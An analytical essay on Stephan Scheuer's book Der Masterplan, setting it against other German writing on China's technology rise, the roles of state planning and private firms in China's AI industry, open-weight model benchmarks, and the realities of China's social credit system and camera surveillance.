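# Stephan Scheuer on China's AI ambitions and the technology rivalry between China and the United States

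## Scheuer's career and the German debate about China's technology

Stephan Scheuer is a German business journalist who covers technology companies and the politics around them. He leads the technology team at Handelsblatt, a business daily in Düsseldorf, and has worked for the paper as a correspondent in Beijing and San Francisco. His book *Der Masterplan* (2018) is about China's bid to lead in high technology. Scheuer argues that the Chinese state and Chinese internet companies are together pulling ahead of the West, that the state uses the same technology to watch its citizens, and that Europe has no answer.

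The contest Scheuer described has since become one of the main conflicts in world politics. The Chinese government wants the country to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030, a goal it set in a 2017 plan. The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rivalry puts Germany in an awkward position, because its companies rely on American software and chips but earn a good part of their money in China. Scheuer has reported from both China and the United States, and fairly early on he published claims that readers can now check.

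### Career and books

Scheuer studied international relations and Chinese studies in Berlin, London and Beijing and trained as a journalist at the German news agency dpa, according to Tech Europe's speaker profile *Stephan Scheuer*. Handelsblatt then sent him to Beijing and later to San Francisco. The dates of these postings are less clear. The Humboldt Foundation, which pays for foreign researchers and professionals to spend time in Germany, names him as the Düsseldorf host of a fellow from China whose research fields included Chinese investment abroad and company takeovers. The fellow's stay began on 1 October 2019, which suggests that Scheuer was working from headquarters by then.

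He has won several awards, including the German Business Film Prize and the Heinrich Heine Journalism Award. Tech Europe does not give the years or the winning works.

Scheuer has written two books. Herder published *Der Masterplan* on 1 September 2018 and offers it to foreign publishers as *The masterplan*. For the expanded 2021 paperback, Scheuer updated facts and figures throughout and added a chapter on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. His other book, *Inside KI* (2024), written with the journalist Larissa Holzki, is about the people who drive the development of AI (KI is the German abbreviation).

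The revision of *Der Masterplan* also corrected a numerical error. In the first edition, Scheuer writes that Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, plans to serve two trillion customers within 20 years, about 260 times the population of the earth. He also spells the number out as a two with twelve zeros. The paperback changes the figure to two billion.

### Why German readers were paying attention in 2018

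German industry had long had a comfortable arrangement with China. Germany sold China machines and good cars, and China used the machines to make cheap goods. In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that would end this arrangement if it worked. It names ten industries in which China wants to lead, including robots and machine tools, electric cars, railway equipment, aircraft and medical devices. Many of these are also important German exports. The planners borrowed from Industrie 4.0, Germany's programme for networked factories. They wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and German suppliers could lose orders if China met the second target.

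The takeover of Kuka a year later made the plan look more real. Kuka, based in Augsburg, builds robot arms that weld car bodies, and it was a favourite example of what Industrie 4.0 was supposed to be. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese maker of air conditioners and kitchen appliances, offered 115 euros a share, which valued the company at about 4.5 billion euros. Sigmar Gabriel, then economics minister, hoped for a rival European bid, but none came. The large German shareholders sold, and Midea ended up with almost 95 percent of the shares.

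Kuka's management welcomed an owner with money and access to the world's largest market for industrial robots, and Midea promised to keep the German sites and jobs until the end of 2023. Critics objected that a company from a protected market was using an open one to buy the kind of technology on its government's list. Their complaint about asymmetry seems fair, since a German company would have had little chance of buying a comparable Chinese one. It is harder to tell whether the purchase was part of a state plan, because Midea is a private company with good commercial reasons to want robots. The German government still widened its powers to examine foreign purchases in 2017.

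The shift also showed in patent filings. Near the front of his book, Scheuer reports that Huawei filed 2,398 applications at the European Patent Office in 2017 and Siemens 2,220. For the paperback he updated the figures to 2019, when Huawei filed 3,524 and Siemens, with 2,619, had dropped to fifth place. He treats the filings as an early sign of which markets Chinese firms mean to enter next. That is reasonable, but the number of applications is a crude measure of inventiveness, because a telecommunications company can file many patents on small pieces of a single technical standard.

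Chinese internet companies were much less familiar than robots and patents to most Germans, who had never used their products. The three largest were Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, or BAT for short.

Baidu runs a search engine. Its founder, Robin Li, a computer scientist who trained in the United States, set out to build the world's leading AI company. By 2018 Baidu was developing self-driving cars with the German suppliers Bosch and Continental. Alibaba handled more transactions a year than eBay and Amazon combined. Its subsidiary Ant Financial ran a payment system that let people pay by phone for almost anything, from street snacks to hospital bills. Tencent, led by its founder Pony Ma, was the world's largest online games company. It also owned WeChat, a messaging app whose roughly one billion users could also order a taxi, book a doctor's appointment or pay their taxes in the app. By January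 2018 Alibaba and Tencent were each worth about 500 billion dollars, in the same range as Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook.

Scheuer's main point about these companies is that foreign firms had begun to copy them. Pony Ma took his first ideas from abroad, but WeChat offered voice and video calls in 2012, and Scheuer notes that WhatsApp followed only three years later. (WhatsApp added voice calls in 2015, but video calls only in 2016.) By the time Scheuer wrote, he saw Silicon Valley firms studying their Chinese rivals for ideas.

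### Sieren, Strittmatter and Scheuer

Three German journalists who had reported from Beijing published books on China in 2018. They agreed that the country was becoming a technological power and that Germans had been slow to notice, but they disagreed about what kind of power it was, and therefore about what Germans should do.

Frank Sieren had the longest experience of the three. He moved to Beijing in August 1994 and has written for most of the large German papers, including Handelsblatt. In *Zukunft? China!* (2018) ("Future? China!"), Sieren begins by admitting that, although he had always been sure China would not collapse, he had been far too cautious about how fast and how successfully it would rise. He attributes this partly to his Cold War schooling, which taught him that communism is far inferior to capitalism and that dictatorships do not last, and partly to clichés that the Chinese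 could copy and obey but not develop anything of their own.

Sieren's evidence is a long list of Chinese successes. The southern city of Shenzhen alone ran some 16,000 electric buses when no German city had a sizeable fleet. China shared the lead in AI with the United States and led the world in online shopping and payment by phone. Sieren overstates some of these successes. He writes that the most valuable start-up in the world was a Chinese facial recognition company, but this was true only among AI start-ups; Uber was worth many times as much. His larger argument, which does not depend on that claim, is that China had become the second-largest economy while still fairly poor, with income per head just under 9,000 dollars a year, compared with over 60,000 in the United States. He calculates that China's output would rise from 12 trillion dollars to 42 trillion if its workers became half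 as productive as American ones, and to 84 trillion if they became equally productive, against 19.4 trillion for the United States. These figures are the result of multiplying by a large population and are not a forecast, though he adds that nothing stands in the way of China reaching the American level one day.

Sieren is realistic about the Chinese government. He describes courts that decide verdicts before the trial, people imprisoned for their opinions, party cells in every company and Western firms that must hand over technology to be allowed in. He wants individual freedom, a free press and the rule of law to survive China's rise, but he denies that Europeans can protect them by lecturing China. He argues that Europeans cannot stop China's rise and can barely influence its course, so they should become strong enough to defend their own interests by learning from their competitor instead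 of looking down on it.

Sieren's best example of this is the Greek port of Piraeus. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund told an indebted Greece to sell state companies. COSCO, a Chinese shipping company that had run two container terminals at the port since 2009, bought 51 percent of the port authority in 2016 for about 280 million euros. By Sieren's account, the port's traffic tripled under Chinese management. In 2017 Greece stopped the EU from jointly criticising China's human rights record. In this account, Europe gave China both the port and the veto. Sieren also argues for good relations on the simpler ground that German carmakers earned nearly 40 percent of their profits in China, for which he thanks the country ("Danke, China!").

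Sieren is less convincing when he speaks for the Chinese public. He holds that the majority supports the authoritarian system, and that the Chinese must decide for themselves what they let their state get away with. The Berlin writer Marko Martin criticised this in *Weltmacht und Menetekel* (2019), a review of Sieren's book and two others for the foreign policy magazine Internationale Politik. Martin asks who had ever asked the Chinese for their opinion. It is a good question, and Sieren's own list of faults strengthens it. Silence is weak evidence of consent in a country that jails people for what they think. Many Chinese may well have been content in 2018, after decades of rising incomes, but one could not tell how many, or how far they accepted being watched. Martin also found that Sieren offered few concrete proposals, and thought little of his idea that Europe should join forces with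 Russia to balance China.

Kai Strittmatter, then China correspondent of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, starts with the people whom Sieren leaves to decide for themselves. In Martin's summary of *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("The reinvention of dictatorship"), he argues that China's rulers have always controlled information, and he had lived with the results for 20 years. Information technology, in his view, now gives them tools that no earlier dictatorship had, because the state can identify, observe and rate citizens anywhere in public at any time. People who know this start to police themselves, and most have little reason to resist, since the party no longer demands sacrifice and lets them shop. Strittmatter quotes teachers who say their pupils know how to get round the censorship with special software, and use it to read gossip about pop stars.

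This partly explains the contentment that Sieren observed, but it is a much less cheerful account. Strittmatter also disputes the claim by some people in the West that Chinese obedience comes from thousands of years of tradition. He points to Taiwan and Hong Kong, which are also Chinese societies and in 2018 had confident citizens who wanted nothing to do with authoritarian rule. He accuses Western companies such as Apple and the academic publisher Springer Nature of bowing to censorship to keep their access to the Chinese market.

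Martin clearly preferred this book to Sieren's. The book is weakest on the difference between what a technology makes possible and what officials do with it. Martin repeats its claim that cameras in some schools register every change in a pupil's face, and that a pupil can be punished for yawning. The argument depends heavily on whether this happened in a few showcase classrooms or across the country, and describing the camera doesn't show which. The same problem arises with the social credit system, a set of blacklists, records and local schemes that the Chinese state uses to try to make people and companies keep laws and contracts. The system featured heavily in German writing about China that year.

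Scheuer admires China's internet companies at least as much as Sieren does, and writes that their products are better than anything else available internationally. He also describes the state in terms Strittmatter could have agreed with, as a one-party government with an unlimited claim to power that is developing a new form of surveillance. The proportions of *Der Masterplan* show that industry interested him most. Five chapters on industries, from online trade to manufacturing, take up about 100 pages, while the chapter on the surveillance state takes up 30 and the closing chapter on Europe's lack of an answer takes up 24.

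One could call this a compromise between the other two, but I think that undersells it.

In Scheuer's account, the same companies develop new technology and work with the state. Baidu, for example, develops self-driving cars with Bosch and Continental and helps to build the platform on which the state wants to rate its citizens. If Scheuer is right, German managers cannot do as Sieren suggests and admire the engineering while leaving the politics to the Chinese. Critics of the dictatorship also have to explain why its companies make things that people like to use.

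Alongside the two German books, Martin reviewed a short book on Xi Jinping by the British China scholar Kerry Brown. Brown calls the Communist Party a parasite on the private sector because it needs private companies for jobs, innovation and growth. On that view, the party cannot put unlimited pressure on them without hurting itself. Scheuer's foreword mostly describes the companies as dependent on the party, since they must submit to it if they want to do business at all.

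Scheuer leaves open there what a European should do when admiration for China's technology conflicts with warnings about it. He urges Germany to hurry so that it isn't left behind, and he warns that the technology comes with a new kind of state control, but this advice doesn't settle whether Bosch should go on working with Baidu.

Martin did not review *Der Masterplan*, and his verdicts on Sieren and Strittmatter don't show how he would have judged it. The best indirect sign of the book's reception is that Herder published a revised edition little more than two years later. In his new foreword, Scheuer writes that Germans had at first welcomed the Chinese technology companies but now regarded some of them with concern. The Berlin think tank SWP (2024) found that Bundestag debates about China had also become more direct and more critical, with a much sharper sense of rivalry and of Germany's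 dependence on Chinese supplies and markets. It found that most participants agreed Germany could not carry on as before.

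## How state plans and private companies built China's AI industry

In the foreword to *Der Masterplan*, Scheuer attributes the success of China's companies to excellent ideas and good products, and adds that the state was involved from the beginning. This gives the companies more credit than the book's title, which suggests that officials designed China's rise and companies merely carried it out. Much of the book is about how the companies' own strengths and the state's involvement combined to produce that success.

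### The argument of *Der Masterplan*

Scheuer begins his account of the state's role with how the government extended fast mobile internet into the countryside. By 2018 more than 700 million Chinese were online, so a company with a good app had an enormous market at home.

The government also kept foreign competitors out of much of this market. Its censorship system, the Great Firewall, blocks Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and slows down other foreign sites. Scheuer thinks the leadership wants both to control what citizens read and to shelter Chinese companies. He says Google, eBay and Uber eventually gave up on China because their Chinese rivals had products that suited local customers better, and because the foreign companies felt that the authorities kept putting them at a disadvantage.

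The foreword does not weigh these reasons against each other, but protection explains Google's case much better than eBay's or Uber's. Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. eBay lost its sellers to Alibaba's Taobao, which charged them no fees, and Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, after an expensive price war.

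Chinese companies still had to compete constantly with each other. Scheuer writes that many start-ups fail and a few survive, and he thinks the pressure makes founders bolder. Slow state banks dominated Chinese finance, and Alibaba and others built what he calls a parallel financial universe beside them. Once customers could pay for almost anything by phone, companies could sell them many more services in the same app. Companies used their success at home as a model for foreign markets, and the Communist Party claimed their skills for its own aims, including surveillance.

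The first chapter after the foreword opens with Xi Jinping at the close of the October 2017 party congress, then covers a new development bank and the "new Silk Road", Xi's programme for linking Asia and Europe. Later chapters cover, roughly in this order, trade, communication, finance, cars, manufacturing, the surveillance state and expansion abroad. The chapter on expansion abroad has only 12 pages, surprisingly few for a book subtitled "China's path to high-tech world domination".

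AI has a small place in this scheme. In the forewords of both editions, Scheuer mentions it by name only once, when he introduces Robin Li's aim of making Baidu the world's leading AI company. He thus introduces leadership in AI as a founder's business goal, without mentioning the government's 2017 AI plan, which had set the same goal for the whole country a year before the book appeared.

### What Scheuer updated for the paperback

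For the paperback, Scheuer corrected Jack Ma's customer target and raised the number of internet users from 700 to 800 million, but he left many other figures unchanged. In both editions, China accounts for just under a fifth of the world economy, exports goods worth more than 2.3 trillion dollars a year and has 13 of the world's 100 most valuable companies. Xi is 65 in both, though he had turned 67 by the time the paperback appeared. Some of the economic figures may still have been roughly right in 2020, but readers cannot tell which ones Scheuer had checked.

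The original and revised editions both give the exchange rate as 1.29 euro cents to the yuan, first as of April 2018 and then as of November 2020, but the real rate was about 13 cents on both dates. This is probably a misplaced decimal point in the notice, not the rate Scheuer used in his calculations.

The patent figures matter more to his argument. Huawei filed 178 more applications than Siemens at the European Patent Office in 2017 and 905 more in 2019, but Scheuer notes in the paperback that Siemens came first in 2018. The order of two companies in a single year is therefore poor evidence of a lasting shift. The sixfold rise in Chinese applications in Europe since 2010, which he also cites, is better evidence. He tends to write "patents" where he means applications, which the office can still refuse.

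Filing in Europe costs money, which supports Scheuer's view that the applications are a sign of where a company hopes to sell. Citations by later patents are a better guide to how useful the inventions are. CIW, in *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that China holds 74.2 percent of the world's AI patents, while American patents receive more than half of these citations. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, so this comparison probably favours the United States somewhat. Even so, patent counts alone would give a badly distorted picture of the AI race.

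### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
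| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The sums are targets for the industry's output, though people sometimes mistake them for government spending. A trillion yuan was then about 150 billion dollars.

The planners acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips. One of their basic principles was "market-dominant", meaning that companies should choose the technical path and develop the products, while the government plans, supports and regulates. On the same page, they praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on great undertakings. Believers in planning and believers in markets can both quote the plan, so it is weak evidence against either side.

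According to Meta-Guide, China's core AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the target for 2030. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the line between core and related industries is unclear, and officials can reach a target partly by counting more companies. Counting more companies would help less with China's goal of becoming the world's main centre of innovation.

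### Planners, entrepreneurs and sceptics

Mayer-Kuckuk (2018), another German journalist, had more faith in the plan than Scheuer. His report from Beijing, *KI für Xi*, has a heading that translates as "The party commands, business follows". His best example is Horizon Robotics, a start-up that makes chips for self-driving cars. The planners did not fund it directly, but their rules can create customers for a company without a subsidy. Because the planners required advanced components sold in China to contain a minimum amount of Chinese work, Audi took an interest in Horizon's chips for its Chinese cars while it planned to buy from the American company Nvidia elsewhere.

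Kai-Fu Lee put entrepreneurs ahead of government. Lee was born in Taiwan, worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google, and now runs Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm in Beijing. When the McKinsey Global Institute asked him about China's advantages in AI, he named data, then entrepreneurs, then government support. In a chapter of his book *AI Superpowers*, titled "Nachahmer im Kolosseum" ("Imitators in the Colosseum") in the German edition, Lee writes that Chinese founders learned by copying American products and then had to beat hundreds of others who had copied the same ones.

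Lee's favourite case is Wang Xing, who copied Facebook, Twitter and Groupon before he built Meituan, a delivery company that brings hot food in about half an hour for a fee of under a dollar. Lee told Bloomberg Businessweek in *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI* that Americans preferred to run the software and leave the deliveries to others. Wang was willing to hire and manage tens of thousands of couriers.

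The state still does a lot in Lee's account. It let Alibaba and Tencent try out payment services before it had settled the rules, and it built the mobile networks. He also described its "guiding funds" in *Kai-Fu Lee*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A city puts money into a private venture fund and lets the fund's managers choose the companies. If the fund makes a profit, the city gives part of its return to the managers and sometimes to the other investors. Mayors compete to make this work because a thriving industry helps them get promoted.

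Lee's account is closer to Scheuer's than the contrast between plans and entrepreneurs suggests. They differ most clearly on the firewall, which Scheuer gives a large role and Lee did not mention in the Bloomberg interview. Lee also had a financial interest, since he was raising money to invest in the companies he praised. Neither man emphasizes foreign capital. In *Chinas Tech-Giganten*, Shen counts it among the main causes of the rise of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, along with the home market and government support.

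Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted both the plan's reach and the size of China's achievement. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) points out that the city of Tianjin had announced a five-billion-dollar AI fund a month before the plan came out. Ministries were already fighting over control of AI policy, and 15 offices ended up sharing responsibility for carrying out the plan. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) also note that the big companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

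To measure China's strength, Ding built an index from chips, data, research and the commercial AI sector, estimating a country's share of the world total for each. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other component for the two countries to tie. Ding rightly called the index a first cut, since a different choice of indicators could change the scores a good deal. He told Axios, in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), that some of the talk about China's advances was "overblown". Lee said in the same year that China had more or less caught up.

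### The crackdown and the failure of Byton

In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, Jack Ma attacked financial regulators and compared Chinese banks to pawnshops. Ant, Alibaba's payment affiliate, was about to raise more than 34 billion dollars in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. The authorities stopped it on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and that summer they ordered app stores to remove Didi days after it listed in New York. In a July 2022 interview, which the University of Bonn's CASSIS lists as *Warum China gegen seine Tech-Elite vorgeht* (2022), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was still asking why Beijing was holding back its own companies.

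Scheuer wrote in 2018 that anyone who wants to do business in China must submit to the party, and the crackdown supports this claim. It fits less well with his picture of a state that wants to harness its companies' success, because officials were willing to seriously damage the most successful ones. He dated his new foreword November 2020, the month officials stopped the Ant sale. In it he lists Alibaba among the companies pushing into Europe but does not mention the sale.

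The episode weakens Lee's argument more, because he had praised the government for letting technology companies push into grey areas and gave payments as his example. The government could withdraw this permission overnight, and it did so in the payments industry. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle in AI policy since 2017, with the balance between control and growth shifting according to how the leadership views China's technology and economy. If they are right, neither the permissive approach Lee described nor the punitive approach of 2021 is the norm.

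The companies survived it. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) presents a book in which Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo argue that Tencent and Alibaba have become essential partners of the state. Scheuer wrote something similar in 2018.

The electric car brand Byton is a smaller embarrassment for Scheuer. His foreword counts it among a new group of start-ups driving innovation, along with the phone maker Xiaomi and the drone maker DJI. Byton suspended its operations in July 2020 and never put a car into mass production, but the paperback still lists it. State-owned investors had funded the company, so its failure shows that official support could not rescue a car that was not ready. The failure is consistent with Scheuer's general account, in which many companies fail, but it suggests that he was better at explaining why China would produce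 strong companies than at identifying them.

The government did not pick especially well either. Xi chose five national champions for AI, according to the account of Lee's book by Harvard's Belfer Center: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Of these, only Alibaba was among the three companies leading the consumer market in early 2026, alongside ByteDance and DeepSeek, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China. Baidu brought out a chatbot in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its founder, Robin Li, has not built the world's leading AI company. Jiang reports in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* that Li has since praised AI in the party newspaper People's Daily as a driver of "new productive forces", a phrase the government favours.

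### From DeepSeek to Kimi

For a while after ChatGPT's release, Ding looked like the best forecaster of the three. The plan's deadline for catching up had passed two years earlier, and the breakthrough had come from an American company. According to The Wire China, it had seemed until then that China might dominate the new era.

DeepSeek changed this impression. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Nvidia's shares then fell nearly 17 percent in a day.

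DeepSeek fits Lee's view best, since a private founder with his own money made the decisions, but none of the three authors had described a company quite like it. It was neither a national champion nor one of Scheuer's internet giants, and it had not grown by competing in a market full of imitators. The state contributed less directly, mainly through the universities that trained DeepSeek's engineers. Large sums of public money came afterwards. MERICS records that in March 2025 the government was preparing a trillion-yuan fund for advanced technology.

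The companies Scheuer writes about have played a larger part in other start-ups. By March 2024 Alibaba had invested in five companies that develop language models. One of them, Moonshot, now makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail the best closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of many tests. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because Kimi's score stayed at 337 while the closed models rose to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

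Raschka's method slightly overstates Kimi's gap at launch, which was 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling the model through its own service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it ahead of three leading American models on a related index and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at half that model's price. Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

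Other measures show open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable. American laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models.

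A lag of a few months is much shorter than most readers of Ding's index would have expected. Scheuer's claim that Chinese products were better than anything else available was plausible for phone payments in 2018, but in December 2026 it holds for AI models only among those that anyone can download.

Ding has since shifted his argument. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that a country gains from a general technology by spreading it through the whole economy, and that China is weak at this. He repeated the point in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview in which he describes a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. The evidence is mixed. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, CSIS cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI, compared with 26.3 percent of Americans. An earlier McKinsey survey had found almost no difference between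 Greater China and North America. Use by individuals is also only part of what Ding means by diffusion, because many workers at a factory can chat with an AI model while its machines run as before.

### How to tell the explanations apart

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee writes that investors responded to China's 2017 AI plan by putting record sums into Chinese AI start-ups, which received 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so it cannot have caused any investment made in the spring. Monthly figures would help to settle how much the plan did. If the surge came in autumn, Lee's evidence would support the view that the plan increased investment.

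The guiding funds allow another test, because cities adopted them at different times. ITIF, an American think tank, found that state-directed money was helping promising companies in regions that private investors neglect. This is evidence that state funding helped, unless officials chose companies that would have done well anyway. A convincing study would compare companies that narrowly won support with companies that narrowly missed it. It would also help to know how much the state spent in total. CIW puts private AI investment in 2025 at 12.4 billion dollars in China and 285.9 billion in the United States, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the spending by government funds.

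ByteDance's TikTok won a huge audience in countries where Facebook and YouTube were free to compete, so China's firewall cannot explain its success there. Tencent spent heavily to promote WeChat abroad, but the app never came close to its position at home. This suggests that protection, or at least an early start in a closed market, contributed more to WeChat's success than to TikTok's.

MERICS finds that the Chinese government gives big chip companies a great deal of money but mostly lets software companies compete freely. China is much stronger in AI models than in chips, which suggests that state money is not the main cause of its success. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, though, because advanced chips are very hard to make and the US government restricts sales of the machines China needs to make them.

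## Surveillance, facial recognition and the social credit system

Scheuer called his chapter on the state "Big Brother trifft Big Data" ("Big Brother meets big data"), and he sets out his main claims about surveillance in just over a page of the foreword. Scheuer writes that the Chinese state wants profiles of every citizen and company that are as complete as possible. Nearly eight million people had already failed its checks for not repaying loans, committing crimes or criticising the government especially loudly, and they could no longer fly or take fast trains. In 2020 a nationwide points system was to start rating citizens and companies and rewarding those who obeyed the law and were loyal to the party. The police wanted access to almost every camera in the country, including those in department stores and private buildings. Baidu was helping to build the platform for the ratings, and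 Alibaba and Tencent had licences to test their own rating systems, from which the state hoped to learn.

Scheuer was mostly right about the cameras, and right that companies help the state watch people. He was wrong about the points system, and his account of the travel bans is misleading.

In the 2021 paperback, Scheuer kept the figure of eight million but changed "Im Jahr 2020 soll" ("in 2020 ... is to") to "Seit dem Jahr 2020 wird" ("since 2020 ... is") in the sentence about the points system. He left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the German now means roughly that since 2020 a points system will be introduced, although no such system had started.

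### Blacklists, points and Sesame Credit

"Social credit" refers to several things that have little to do with each other. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, distinguished three parts in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019): credit reports for lenders, much like those in other countries; blacklists that help authorities enforce laws; and campaigns to teach people honesty. Almost all the flight bans came from one blacklist, which the courts keep.

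The court list exists because many people who lose a lawsuit in China don't pay. The winner can ask the court to enforce the judgment. If the court finds that the debtor is able to pay but refuses, or is hiding assets, it can put the debtor on the list and publish the name. The debtor then cannot buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains. According to MERICS (2018), listed debtors also cannot send their children to a private school. The restrictions are meant to stop people who say they cannot pay their debts from spending money on luxuries. Debtors who pay come off the list.

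Scheuer's figure of nearly eight million roughly matches the size of this list in 2017. So the people he describes had mostly ignored a court order, rather than failed a check of a comprehensive profile.

Local point schemes and Sesame Credit, a score from Alibaba's payment affiliate Ant, work differently:

| | Court blacklist | Local point schemes | Sesame Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Courts | Cities and counties | Ant |
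| Whom it covers | People and companies that ignore judgments | Residents of the area | Customers who sign up |
| What counts | An unfulfilled judgment | Mostly offences and good deeds | Payment history and other customer data |
| What follows | No flights or fast trains | Mostly small perks | Rentals without a deposit and similar perks |

A few dozen places set up point schemes. In Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for offences such as traffic violations and gained some for volunteering. Daum found that residents lost points for breaking legal obligations, and that the normal penalty for the offence was far worse than the lower score. A drunk driver, for example, has more to fear from a criminal conviction. Most residents had never heard of even the best-known schemes.

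Daum's description fits the schemes of 2019 better than some earlier ones. In 2010 officials in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, deducted points from people who petitioned higher authorities in ways the county officials disliked. This resembles the reward for loyalty that Scheuer describes, but Chinese state media criticised the scheme and it did not become the national model.

Sesame Credit, which gives each user a score between 350 and 950, is probably the main reason foreigners think of social credit as a number. Scheuer is wrong about the licences. In 2015 China's central bank told eight companies, including affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent, to prepare to rate consumers, but it never licensed them individually. It worried, among other things, that they would be rating their own customers. In early 2018, some months before *Der Masterplan* came out, the bank licensed a joint company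 in which all eight held shares.

Scheuer's claim that companies and the state worked together is better supported. The Supreme People's Court passed its blacklist to Ant, which lowered the scores of people on it. Baidu helped to build Credit China, a government website that publishes blacklists and company records. But the website doesn't calculate a score for every citizen, and neither the government's 2014 plan for social credit nor any other high-level document that Daum examined mentions one. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee calls the idea "more bogeyman than reality".

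Scheuer's claim is closer to the truth for companies. Regulators grade them, though usually only within one industry. A serious offence can still have consequences elsewhere. A company that sells tainted food, for example, may find it harder to get permission to trade securities. MERICS also lists restricted access to public contracts, land and subsidies among the consequences.

In 2018 Scheuer was repeating what many experts believed. *Ich sammele, also bin ich (Social Credit)* (2018), from the German big data research project ABIDA, likewise said the system would start nationwide in 2020. Stol.it, a news site in South Tyrol, quoted Sebastian Heilmann, then director of MERICS, as calling the plan the most ambitious Orwellian project in human history. But in January 2018 Maximilian Mayer, then a professor in Shanghai, told a workshop in Berlin that the one comprehensive system would not arrive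 in the form people were describing, according to the workshop report by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

The paperback is harder to excuse because, by the time Scheuer revised it, Daum had published his correction and *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg, 2020) had described social credit as a package of many policies rather than a single system. The Chinese government later drafted lists of the data that could count and the punishments that could follow, and Daum wrote for the Jamestown Foundation that these lists also concentrated on legal violations.

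It is still hard to know what Chinese people think of these systems. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users in 2018, and about 80 percent approved of social credit. But only about 7 percent said they took part in a government scheme, so many were probably thinking of Sesame Credit and its perks. Rieger and his co-authors surveyed students at three Chinese universities and warned against concluding too readily that approval is broad.

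### Liu Hu and the critics on the list

The best-known critic on the court list is Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had accused officials of corruption. In 2013 the police detained him for almost a year. He later lost a defamation case, and the court ordered him to apologise and pay. In 2017 he tried to book a flight and found that he was on the blacklist. Liu told foreign reporters that he had published an apology but that the court had dismissed it as insincere.

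At least one loud critic of officials was on the list, as Scheuer writes, but he leaves out the legal reason, which was that Liu had not carried out a court judgment. That reason would make a large difference in many countries, but it matters less in China because the party controls the courts. An official who wins a defamation case can get a journalist banned from flying even if criticism is not a legal ground for the ban. Daum raises this problem when he asks whether the real issue is how China enforces its laws or the unjust laws themselves, such as those that limit speech.

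He also called the criteria for some other blacklists "unnervingly vague", according to China Digital Times. Mareike Ohlberg, then at MERICS, went further in its piece *The CCP sets the criteria for China's credit rating 'plus'*, writing that one use of social credit is to discourage dissent.

Researchers could estimate how many people are in Liu's position by looking up a sample of the case numbers that the court publishes with the names and counting the defamation cases. I suspect they would find very few among a great many unpaid debts. Scheuer puts loud critics beside debtors and criminals as if they were a group of similar importance, but Liu's case is not enough to show that they are.

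### What the police can see

Mao Ya, a 40-year-old mother, told the Washington Post that she liked the camera that recognised her face and opened the door of her apartment building when she was carrying shopping. The same camera let the police see who came and went, according to the Post's article *In China, facial recognition is sharp end of a drive for total surveillance* (2018). This is good evidence for Scheuer's claim that the police wanted to use cameras in private buildings.

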